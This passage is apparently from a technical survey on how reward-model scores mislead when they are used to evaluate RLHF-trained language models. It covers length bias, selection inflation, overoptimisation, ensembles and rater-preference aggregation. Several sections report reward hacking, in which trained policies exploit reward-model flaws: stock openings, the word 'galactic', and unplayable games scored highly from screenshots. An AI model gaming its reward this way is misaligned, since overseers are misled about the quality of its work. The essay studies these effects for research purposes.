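An answer may be longer because it includes a step, a useful example or a necessary warning that a shorter answer leaves out. If fine-tuning teaches a model to add such material, the regression on length will subtract the improvement along with the effect of any padding. Similarly, a correction for lists will subtract the benefit of a list that makes instructions easier to follow.

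Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, give some evidence that added length sometimes improves quality and sometimes doesn't. They trained language models with simple, hand-written rewards and measured quality with a large reward model. When the training reward was length alone, measured quality rose for the first 1,000 steps and then fell. It rose much more reliably when the reward for open-ended questions combined length with relevance and a penalty for repetition, and the reward for factual questions favoured agreement with a reference answer. The large reward model may itself favour longer answers, so this is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

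Benchmark accuracy cannot show whether correcting a reward model has removed a bias or a real merit. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic calculated on a fixed set of benchmark answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if it uses the true quality of those answers. Two starting models can give the same benchmark results and still respond differently to the corrected reward. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers can optimise a model with the original reward and again with the corrected one, then compare the answers. The correction succeeded if true quality rises and the other suspect features stay the same. It substituted one bias for another if quality does not rise but another feature, such as confidence, changes. It overcorrected if quality falls and nothing else changes. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published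 works on correcting preference-trained models, and none reported enough to show a successful correction.

A study that only compares two finished models can test the effect of length more directly by rewriting their answers. An editor can shorten the longer model's answers without removing any information, and readers can compare them with the originals without knowing which are which. If readers like both versions equally but the shortened one gets a lower reward score, padding had raised the score. The editor can also remove the added information while keeping the length the same. If readers then prefer the original, at least part of the extra length was useful.

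Human choices can also show how much of the length effect to remove. Suppose the reward score rises by 0.3 per 100 tokens, but the log-odds of readers preferring an answer rise by only 0.1. If the reward model's scores are accurate as log-odds, then of the 0.45-point gain from 150 extra tokens, 0.15 matches what readers want and 0.30 is excess. Subtracting the full 0.45 would penalise the longer model for something readers value. The choice of readers also matters. Kim and Seo cite earlier evidence that crowd workers often judge by surface properties, while experts pay more attention to factual accuracy and completeness. If crowd workers supply the comparisons, their taste for length may be counted as quality.

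## Scoring a model that was trained to score well

A reward model's errors matter most when it scores answers from a language model that was trained to score well on it. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, and some answers score highly only because the reward model overrates them. If training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Reporting the score as a measure of quality then counts the overrating as improvement.

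### The evaluator's part in training

The size of the problem depends on what the evaluating reward model had to do with the policy's training.

| Evaluating reward model | Example | Effect on the trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied the training signal | The reward model used in PPO also produces the reported mean | Every error that the policy learned to exploit counts as quality |
| Shares preference data or a base model with the training signal | A public reward model fitted to the pairs used for DPO | Errors common to both count as quality |
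| Has separate data and a separate base model, but helped to choose the checkpoint or settings | The researcher keeps whichever of 20 checkpoints it scores highest | A smaller overstatement, from picking a high score |
| Had no part in training or selection | A reward model first used after the policy was final | No deliberate inflation, but ordinary biases and any common errors remain |

When a DPO policy and the reward model that evaluates it are trained on the same preference pairs, both learn the same annotators' habits, so the score is not an independent measure of quality. Studies can easily overlook this because DPO doesn't use a reward model to score the policy's answers during training. The same problem arises when one reward model picks the examples for supervised fine-tuning and a closely related one scores the result.

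Held-out prompts do not solve this, because a reward model's errors usually concern features that can appear in an answer to any prompt. They guard against a policy that has memorised good answers to particular prompts. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained one policy to reply to counselling patients and another to write short stories, each against a reward model fitted to human preferences. On 1,000 held-out conversations, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. On 971 held-out story prompts, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic".

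Razin and colleagues likewise found nearly identical rewards on training and test prompts after six passes through the training data. A gap would have suggested memorisation, but the lack of one is not evidence for or against overoptimisation, because the features the model exploits raise the score on both sets.

### The selection effect

Choosing completions by their scores inflates those scores even when the reward model has no systematic bias. Suppose a completion of quality *q* gets the score $s=q+e$, where *e* is the reward model's error. Quality and error vary between completions as independent normal variables, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

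A researcher samples 16 completions and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 16 standard normal values averages 1.77, and the score has a standard deviation of √2, so the kept completion scores $1.77\times\sqrt2\approx2.50$ on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts for half of that average, about 1.25. The reported gain is therefore twice the real gain in quality, even though the error averages zero over all completions.

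A second reward model helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. If the two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the second model's expected score for the kept completion is

$$\mathbb{E}[s_2]=\mathbb{E}[q]+\mathbb{E}[e_2]=1.25+1.25\,\rho.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the second reward model measures a gain of about 1.87, which still includes half of the overstatement. With a correlation of 0, it measures the correct gain of 1.25.

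The effect can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose that fine-tuning on expert answers raises model A's quality by 1.8 without using the reward model. Its mean score also rises by 1.8, because nothing has selected for the reward model's errors. Best-of-16 raises model B's quality by 1.25 and its mean score by 2.50. B then has the higher mean score, although A's answers are better.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect. Under the same assumptions, the best policy at a given KL divergence from the starting model raises quality by *d* and the score by 2*d*, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. A KL penalty reduces both gains but leaves their ratio unchanged.

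Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, extend the calculation to errors of any size. If quality has variance $\sigma_q^2$ and error has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the real share of the reported gain is $\sigma_q^2/(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2)$. They relate this share to pairwise accuracy numerically, but for normal variables the relation simplifies to

$$\text{real share}=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(p-\tfrac12)\big),$$

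where *p* is the reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own answers.

| Pairwise accuracy | Real share of the reported gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

These accuracies are for true quality. Human votes are noisy, so a reward model that matches 60 per cent of them may be right about quality more often than that. Still, a reward model with moderate accuracy can correctly rank two models that weren't trained on it, yet greatly overstate the progress of a model that was.

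### Rare but very large errors

Normally distributed errors are relatively harmless because extremely large ones almost never occur. Many real quantities have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but not negligible. Suppose one completion in 100 triggers a fault in the reward model that adds a random amount between 10 and 1,000 points to the completion's score, and the other assumptions stay the same. A completion with the fault almost always outscores those without it, but its quality is only average.

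| Completions sampled | Chance of at least one fault | True gain without faults | True gain with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 99% | 2.15 | 0.01 |

With 500 completions, the selected answer is on average no better than a random one, but its score is in the hundreds. An evaluator with the same fault would show an enormous improvement, while one without it would reveal the problem immediately.

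Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty may not prevent a model from raising its score without improving its answers. If an answer scores a million points, a policy that produces it once in 100,000 samples gains 10 points of mean reward and hardly moves from the starting model. They prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high mean reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while its answers are no better than before. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty improves the answers. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the theorem is mainly a warning about other rewards. It is also a reason to report win rates, which limit the influence of any single answer.

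### Experiments with a proxy and a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimisation directly would require people to rate new answers throughout training. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model, the gold reward model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

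The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With *d* again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score *R* with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constant *a* describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and *b* describes how quickly that improvement deteriorates. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-N and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of about $\log N-(N-1)/N$, and *d* is its square root, or 1.35 for 16 samples. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.2, the best-of-N gold score would peak at a *d* of 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and return to its starting level at a *d* of 5.

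Independent normal errors cannot produce such a peak. In the selection example, they make the real gain half the reported one, but quality still rises roughly in proportion to *d*, without limit. The proxies' errors must therefore have been worse than errors of this kind, either because some were extremely large or because the features they scored too highly made the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues also found that *a* and *b* changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and that larger proxies allowed higher gold scores. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N did for a similar gain. KL divergence alone therefore does not measure how much a policy has been optimised, and equal divergence does not make two policies trained by different methods equally safe to score.

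Baldo and colleagues observed the same divergence using outside benchmarks instead of a gold reward model. When they trained on the reward model alone for 200 steps, the reward score rose throughout. But the story-writing policy's score on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark, peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8, and the counselling policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, fell from 3.69 to 3.37.

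In the comparison method, a language model reads samples during training, describes any bad habits the reward model seems to encourage, and adds a penalty for each one. The table gives averages over the checkpoints evaluated in the last 50 steps.

| Task and training | Mean reward | Outside benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.84 |
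| Stories, reward model only | 12.19 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 60.8 |

On both tasks, the policy with the higher mean reward had the lower benchmark score, so choosing by mean reward alone would have meant picking the wrong policy each time. Language models rather than people scored MindEval. GLM 5.2, which produced these MindEval figures, also wrote the penalties, so it may have favoured policies that avoided the habits it had described. But the gap was about as large when Kimi K3, a different language model, did the scoring (3.59 against 4.05).

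Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model. They built about 15,000 new training pairs in which the rejected answer showed one of the bad habits, and added them to the original 30,000. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed, rising from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. A policy trained on the new reward model developed mostly different habits, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell. The new pairs had corrected known errors but left others for the policy to exploit, and accuracy on a fixed test set showed neither the correction nor the remaining errors.

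### What the gold standard leaves out

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a larger set of proxy and gold experiments on creative writing. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories in which the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. The researchers then used it to label more pairs of human-written stories, and trained smaller Qwen3 models on those pairs as proxies.

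These proxies were judges that read two stories and chose the better one, without giving either a score. Some answered immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. Each judge then trained a policy through online DPO, in which the policy repeatedly writes two new stories for a prompt and learns from the judge's choice.

On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. Yet policies trained by the answer-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings, and the lead was statistically clear in five. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. Policies trained by the reasoning judges also lost more between their peak and final checkpoint, an average of 130 points compared with 60. The two kinds of judge had different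 training methods, so the experiment does not show that writing out the reasoning caused the difference.

Policy size also mattered. With the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130. These are single training runs, but a larger policy may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. If so, a judge that is safe for a given number of training steps with a small model may not be safe for as many with a large one.

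Raychev and colleagues warn that their gold standard is a learned model, and that its agreement with votes on human stories may not extend to stories by a trained policy. The proxies came from the same model family and were trained on its labels. The gold evaluator also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared more preferences with the answer-only judges. As a check, a much larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the best checkpoints of both kinds in two settings. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 points), which neither confirms nor refutes the advantage.

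The gold evaluator was also used to choose the peak checkpoints that it rated, which adds a selection effect. It gave a high rating to a policy that began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line, which a reader of several stories would notice at once.

The same limitation applies to Gao and colleagues' experiments and to those of Wen and Razin, which all use a learned reward model as the ground truth and so measure how far a proxy departs from another reward model. If both models overrate long answers, for example, a policy that learns to pad its answers will appear to improve on both. Experiments of this kind can therefore understate how much overoptimisation people would see.

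### What a reward model's accuracy predicts

Wen and colleagues tested how well pairwise accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold standard, with the others as proxies. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and calculated its gain in gold score as a share of the gain from optimising against the gold model directly with the same procedure.

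Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate proxies tended to give better policies, but proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different ones. Most of the proxies were between 70 and 80 per cent accurate. Selecting from more completions hardly ever lowered the gold score when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, but the score eventually fell for nearly every proxy when 15 per cent of the labels in the gold model's training data were reversed.

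For best-of-N on mathematics problems, results correlated at 0.61 with the reward models' accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only at 0.24 to 0.34 with their accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. This pattern did not appear with PPO. Testing five answers per prompt instead of two improved the predictions slightly. Calibration error, in the usual statistical sense, barely predicted the results.

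Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They report that moderately accurate reward models produce better language models than the most accurate ones do. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The reward models for relevance ranged from 49 to 69 per cent accuracy. For all three properties, the best results came from reward models below the top of the accuracy range.

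Chen and colleagues measured these results with three other reward models, which were 70, 78 and 71 per cent accurate. The best reward models used for training were 69, 77 and 70 per cent accurate, so the evaluators were hardly more accurate. Some of the apparent advantage of moderate accuracy could therefore come from the evaluators' errors. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that the most accurate reward model is not always the best choice for training, but they do not show that accuracy itself does harm.

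Razin and colleagues offer a better explanation of why accuracy is not enough. A policy learns from the differences between the scores of its own likely answers, so if those differences are small, it learns little about which answers to favour. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, so this minimum time grows as the variance shrinks. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can work well for one policy and poorly for another.

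Their experiments compared seven rewards, including the ground truth and a compressed copy of it. After one pass through the training data, the variance of the scores correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28. The second correlation was negative partly because the rewards included the compressed copy, which was perfectly accurate but slow to train with. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

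High variance can also make the reported gain misleading. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the largest increase in its own score for every starting policy. But it was inaccurate, and the policies trained with it did not have the highest true reward. Ranking training methods by how much each raises its own reward would have favoured RM-Gemma-2B.

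A reward model can therefore be a good training signal without being a good measure, and vice versa. To train a policy, it has to separate the answers that the policy currently produces, and a few errors do little harm if training stops early, but to measure the result it has to remain accurate on the answers produced after training. Training with the compressed copy of the ground truth was slow, but that copy would count wins between two policies without error. A reward model that has been used to train an excellent policy is still a poor measure of that policy's improvement, because the policy has learned to produce answers that the model wrongly scores highly as well as ones that deserve their scores.

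### Ensembles and their common errors

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) used the proxy and gold design to test three ways of combining them: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. Taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement both nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced it, and combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it.

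The selection example shows why averaging helps and where it stops helping. Suppose that *K* reward models each have an error variance of 1, and that any two have errors with a correlation of ρ. The error of their average has variance

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}.$$

More members shrink the second term but not the first. The table gives the results of best-of-16 selection when ρ is 0.5.

| Reward models averaged | Gain reported by the ensemble | True gain |
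|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.39 |
| Unlimited | 2.16 | 1.44 |

Using an ensemble of four reward models improves the selected answers and makes the reported gain more accurate. But even an unlimited number of models would overstate the gain by half, because they all share the same error. Taking the lowest score, or penalising disagreement, protects against answers that only some models overrate, but not against answers that all of them overrate, because the models then agree and even the lowest score is too high.

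Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members started from separately pretrained language models than when the members differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model, but policies still learned to exploit errors that all the members made. Members that learn from the same preference data are likely to share some errors, whatever language models they start from.

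An ensemble used for evaluation has the same limits. If it includes the reward model used to train the policy, that model's inflated score raises the average. The most useful model to add is one trained on different preference data, and disagreement between its scores and the training reward is more informative than their average.

### A reward that judged games from screenshots

*CogEvol* (2026) describes models that turn a lesson brief into slides or an interactive web page. For web pages, the project used the same reward to train the models and to score them. In the first version of this reward, language-model judges examined static images of each page. The reward did not test whether a page responded to the user, which matters most for educational games. The models learned to produce games that had an attractive opening screen but could not be played.

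Under the old reward, the larger model's score on games had dropped by 9.7 points. The team then added a program that operates the controls in a browser and scores unresponsive pages zero. Under the new reward, the same model scored 18.8 out of 100 on games, 36 points below the model it had been trained from. The two versions use different scales, so the drops are not strictly comparable, but the old scores did not show how badly the games failed. A model trained with the new reward scored 57.6.

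Human test results changed in the same direction. Testers found 6 of 24 pages unusable before the correction and 3 of 30 afterwards, though the samples are small and the prompts differed between the two rounds. An outside benchmark that compares the structure of interactive pages with an ideal structure did not detect the problem. The old model scored 57.96 on it and the new one 57.50. The benchmark covers computer-science topics and does not test whether games work. An evaluator that was not used in training can therefore still miss a failure if it measures something else.

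*CogEvol* also compares the new reward with human ratings of 128 pages. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25. Training on the reward may have inflated its scores, but the evidence doesn't establish this. *CogEvol* attributes the gap to the rater giving low marks more often, and the sample included pages from a small model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. The rankings also agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75. If people rated pages from the same model before and after training, overoptimisation would widen the gap, whereas a strict rater would leave it roughly the same.

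## Whether equally good but different answers get equal scores

A prompt such as "write a metaphor about time" has many good answers, some of which language models write very often and others rarely. If readers find a common metaphor and a rare one equally good, a valid measure of quality should give them equal scores, at least on average. If a reward model consistently scored familiar answers higher, any model that writes less predictably would get a lower mean reward, and adding more prompts to a study would not correct this.

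Language models very often give familiar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, researchers had 25 language models each write 50 metaphors about time. When they plotted the 1,250 answers by similarity of meaning, they found two main clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

### The Infinity-Chat ratings

The same researchers built Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, and used part of it to test reward models. For each of 50 requests, they pooled answers from many language models, sorted them into 15 clusters and picked one answer from each cluster, so rare ideas had the same chance of appearing as common ones. Twenty-five people rated each of the 750 answers from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. The researchers also formed ten pairs of answers to each request. For each pair, 25 people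 marked one answer as much better or slightly better, or marked the two as similar, giving 12,500 labels.

They then scored the answers with six reward models that rank highly on RewardBench and correlated the scores with the average human ratings. For the pairs, they correlated the difference between the two scores with the human preference. They expected lower correlations among answers of similar quality, because reward models learn mostly from clearer differences. To find answers of similar quality, they removed those with unusually high or low ratings. The strictest rule left 598 answers. For the pairs, it kept the 300 that people most often called similar.

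| Reward model | All 750 answers | 598 answers of similar quality | All 500 pairs | 300 most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
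| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

*Artificial Hivemind* describes these correlations as Spearman in its captions but as Pearson in its main text, so it is unclear which they are. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the answers, while Pearson also uses the size of the differences between scores. The two could differ noticeably for a reward model with a few extreme scores.

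The correlations are modest even on the full sets. Five of the six reward models did worse on pairs than on single answers. Comparing answers to the same request removes the undetermined constants, but it also removes any agreement about which requests tend to get good answers. Only Nemotron did better on pairs, as one would expect if its constants varied widely between requests.

The correlations also fell where people disagreed. For five of the reward models, they ranged from 0.16 to 0.40 across all pairs but only from about 0 to 0.17 across the 325 most contested. For single answers, the researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is highest when the ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5. The average correlation was 0.29 for the 120 answers with the highest entropy, 0.18 for the top 60 and close to zero for the top 30, although a correlation based on 30 answers has a margin of error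 of about 0.36.

### What a narrower range does to a correlation

The researchers conclude that reward models are poorly calibrated for alternative answers of similar quality. The fall in the correlations is weak evidence for this, because selecting answers with similar ratings lowers the correlation for any imperfect scorer, biased or not. For example, a ruler with a random error of a centimetre would rank a mixed crowd by height quite well, but would do badly with people whose heights all lie within a centimetre of one another.

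The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that reward scores rise in a straight line with human ratings, apart from random errors that are equally large at every rating. If the correlation over all the answers is ρ, and the standard deviation of the ratings in the selected group is *u* times its original value, the correlation in the group is

$$\rho'=\frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+u^2\rho^2}}.$$

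If the ratings follow a bell curve, keeping the middle 598 of 750 answers reduces their standard deviation to about 66 per cent of the original. The average correlation should then fall from 0.33 to about 0.22 even without any bias, and it fell to 0.21. The same calculation for the pairs gives an expected fall from 0.20 to 0.09, which matches the observed fall. This match is less informative because the researchers selected pairs by how many people called the answers similar, not by the average preference.

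*Artificial Hivemind* tries several other ways of selecting answers of similar quality. One takes the whole pool of answers and keeps the group with the narrowest range of ratings:

| Share of answers kept | Correlation expected from the narrower range alone | Observed average for the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

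The expected figures again assume a bell curve, but the observed figures fall both above and below them, so there is little sign of a bias.

Other methods select answers within each request, for example by keeping the six of its 15 answers with the closest ratings. Ratings can still differ between requests, so the overall range stays wider than with selection from the whole pool. With 40 per cent of the answers kept, the average correlation for reward models was between 0.28 and 0.33 with these methods, hardly lower than on the full set, but between 0.10 and 0.16 when answers were selected from the whole pool. The researchers describe their findings as consistent across methods, but for reward models the correlation falls sharply only when the overall range of ratings narrows.

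A reward model could still keep its correlation of 0.3 while consistently scoring the river metaphor above an equally good but rarer one. Once answers have been selected within each request, most of the remaining differences in rating are probably between requests, so the correlation could stay high because the scores reflect which requests got better answers. Landesberg found that this kind of agreement made up most of the overall correlation for GPT-5.

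The selection of contested answers has a similar problem. If ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average has to be 3, so the answers with the highest entropy all have averages near 3. A pair with equal numbers of people on each side also has an average preference near zero. The results were quite different when disagreement was measured by the share of people who did not choose the most common rating. The average correlation for reward models was then 0.36 for the 120 most contested answers and 0.38 for the top 30, both higher than on the full set. Disagreement alone therefore does not reliably lower the correlation.

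### A comparison that would settle it

The 25 ratings per answer allow a fairer test. Researchers could divide the raters into three groups and use the first group's ratings to select answers of similar quality. For those answers, they could then measure how well the second group's average rating predicts the third's, and how well the reward model's score does. If the correlation between the two human groups falls as much as the reward model's, the narrower range explains both drops. If it falls less, the reward model is missing differences that people can see.

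Testing for a preference for common answers requires a measure of how common each answer is. The clustering provides one, since a metaphor from a cluster with hundreds of answers expresses a more common idea than one from a cluster with five. Researchers could fit

$$r_{ij}=\alpha_i+\beta h_{ij}+\gamma c_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the score of answer *j* to request *i*, $h_{ij}$ is its average human rating and $c_{ij}$ is the logarithm of the size of its cluster. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs the constant for each request. A positive γ would mean that the reward model gives common ideas higher scores than people's ratings justify.

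An average of 25 ratings still contains error, so if common ideas are better, γ will partly reflect quality that the ratings miss. Separate groups of raters make it possible to correct for this. The regression should also include length, which may differ between common and rare answers.

### What one score does with disagreement

Some differences in score between equally good answers come from the Bradley-Terry model and not from errors in the reward model. If 55 per cent of people prefer one metaphor to another, the fitted difference is

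$$\log\frac{0.55}{0.45}\approx0.20.$$

The difference in reward is 0.20 if every reader is nearly indifferent and chooses the first metaphor slightly more often than the second. It is also 0.20 if 55 per cent of readers love the first and dislike the second, while the other 45 per cent feel the opposite. A single score therefore cannot distinguish two interchangeable answers from two answers that appeal to different audiences. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that training can turn the small reward gap produced by a slight majority into a strong preference for the majority's view.

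*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this problem as hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. One example is the annotator's identity. Another is the instruction behind a comparison, since some annotators for a public Anthropic dataset judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets has to combine two standards with no information about which one applied to each pair.

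They prove that the Bradley-Terry fit combines hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count of an answer *a* is

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b),$$

where 𝒜 is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*. The fitted reward puts the answers in the same order as their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score, with a small penalty that keeps the scores finite.

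Borda count can reverse a majority preference. Suppose that 55 of 100 readers rank a river metaphor first, a weaver second and a thief third, and that the other 45 rank the weaver first, the thief second and the river third. The river wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. The weaver wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with the river and all of its comparisons with the thief, an average of 72.5 per cent. The reward model therefore scores the weaver above the river, although most readers prefer the river. If the annotators had never seen the thief, the model would have scored the river higher.

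Borda count also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score that information lower. The majority gains slightly, but the low-income students lose a great deal. Regression on ratings would converge to the average benefit over all users if the ratings could capture the size of each benefit.

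For open-ended writing, this creates a conflict over what "equally good" means. *Artificial Hivemind* counts two answers as equally good when their average ratings are the same. In the following invented example, a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry reward model still gives them different scores:

| Readers | Conventional metaphor | Unusual metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of readers | 3 | 2 |
| One-third of readers | 3 | 5 |
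| Average rating | 3 | 3 |
| Share who prefer it | 67% | 33% |

The conventional metaphor scores 0.69 higher than the unusual one, even though their average ratings are equal. If two-thirds of readers instead gave the unusual metaphor a 4 and the rest gave it a 1, its average would still be 3, but it would score 0.69 higher than the conventional one. The Bradley-Terry model therefore undervalues answers that a minority loves, compared with answers that most people find slightly better, whether or not they are unusual. If a minority of readers tends to love unusual writing while most find conventional writing slightly better, a reward model will score unusual writing lower than its average rating warrants, even with perfect preference data.

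Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution can indicate that hidden context affects people's judgements of the answer. When they trained such a model on Anthropic's combined data, it detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without being given the instruction that each annotator had followed. In an evaluation of writing, reporting the width alongside the score could help separate answers that nobody minds from answers that divide readers. However, a wide distribution may also reflect careless labelling, and only ratings from identifiable groups of readers can distinguish the two causes.

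### Preferences stated in the prompt

Readers want different things from an answer, and a good reward model should at least adjust its scores when the prompt specifies what the reader wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in each set respond to the same request but differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then wrote a new prompt that made that answer the best of the four. For a request about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so every set has 12 prompts.

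The most accurate of the 24 reward models tested chose correctly in 69.97 per cent of pairs, and the best result for picking the right answer out of four was 49.27 per cent. Guessing would give 50 and 25 per cent. A reward model that always ranked the four answers in the same order would get exactly those scores too, because each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the others. A reward model that followed the stated preference on 40 per cent of pairs and a fixed ranking on the rest would get about the same score as the best pairwise result. The implicit reward from a Llama model trained with DPO chose correctly in 55.4 per cent of pairs, barely better than a fixed ranking.

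Language models wrote the prompts and did most of the quality control, and the researchers inspected a fifth of the sets by hand. Some of the errors may therefore come from prompts that do not clearly favour one answer. Each prompt has one intended winner, so the test also does not measure whether equally good answers get equal scores. It is still relevant, because if a reward model's ranking often stays the same when the prompt states a preference, nothing would correct that ranking when the prompt states none, as in "write a metaphor about time". Scoring the four answers with the original request would reveal the ranking, and human ratings could show how far readers share it.

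### Typicality bias in annotators

Annotators may prefer predictable text, and a reward model would learn this preference from their choices. A 2025 paper by Zhang and others, *Verbalized Sampling*, calls this typicality bias. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour answers to which an untuned language model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that captured people's preferences perfectly would therefore still score conventional answers higher, and collecting more preferences would not remove this bias.

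Even a small preference for predictable text can produce a noticeable gap in scores. Suppose that annotators' log-odds of choosing an answer rise by 0.02 for each unit of its log-probability. If two equally good metaphors have log-probabilities of −40 and −60, the more predictable one scores 0.4 higher, which means annotators are predicted to choose it 60 per cent of the time.

Two correct answers can still differ in quality. The more predictable one may be clearer, better organised or more fluent, which would give annotators a good reason to choose it. Metaphors and stories have no correct answer, so a fair test has to match them for quality in some other way.

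The Infinity-Chat ratings provide some evidence on creative and other open-ended requests. The researchers calculated how predictable each answer was to 56 language models. On average, predictability correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings, slightly higher than the reward models' 0.33. On the pairs, where differences between requests cannot contribute to the correlation, most of the 56 correlations were around 0.4. People therefore tended to prefer predictable answers. This fits the typicality claim, but it would also happen if the less predictable answers were more often confused or incomplete. Choosing one answer from every cluster may have included some answers like this.

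### Typicality bias in LLM judges

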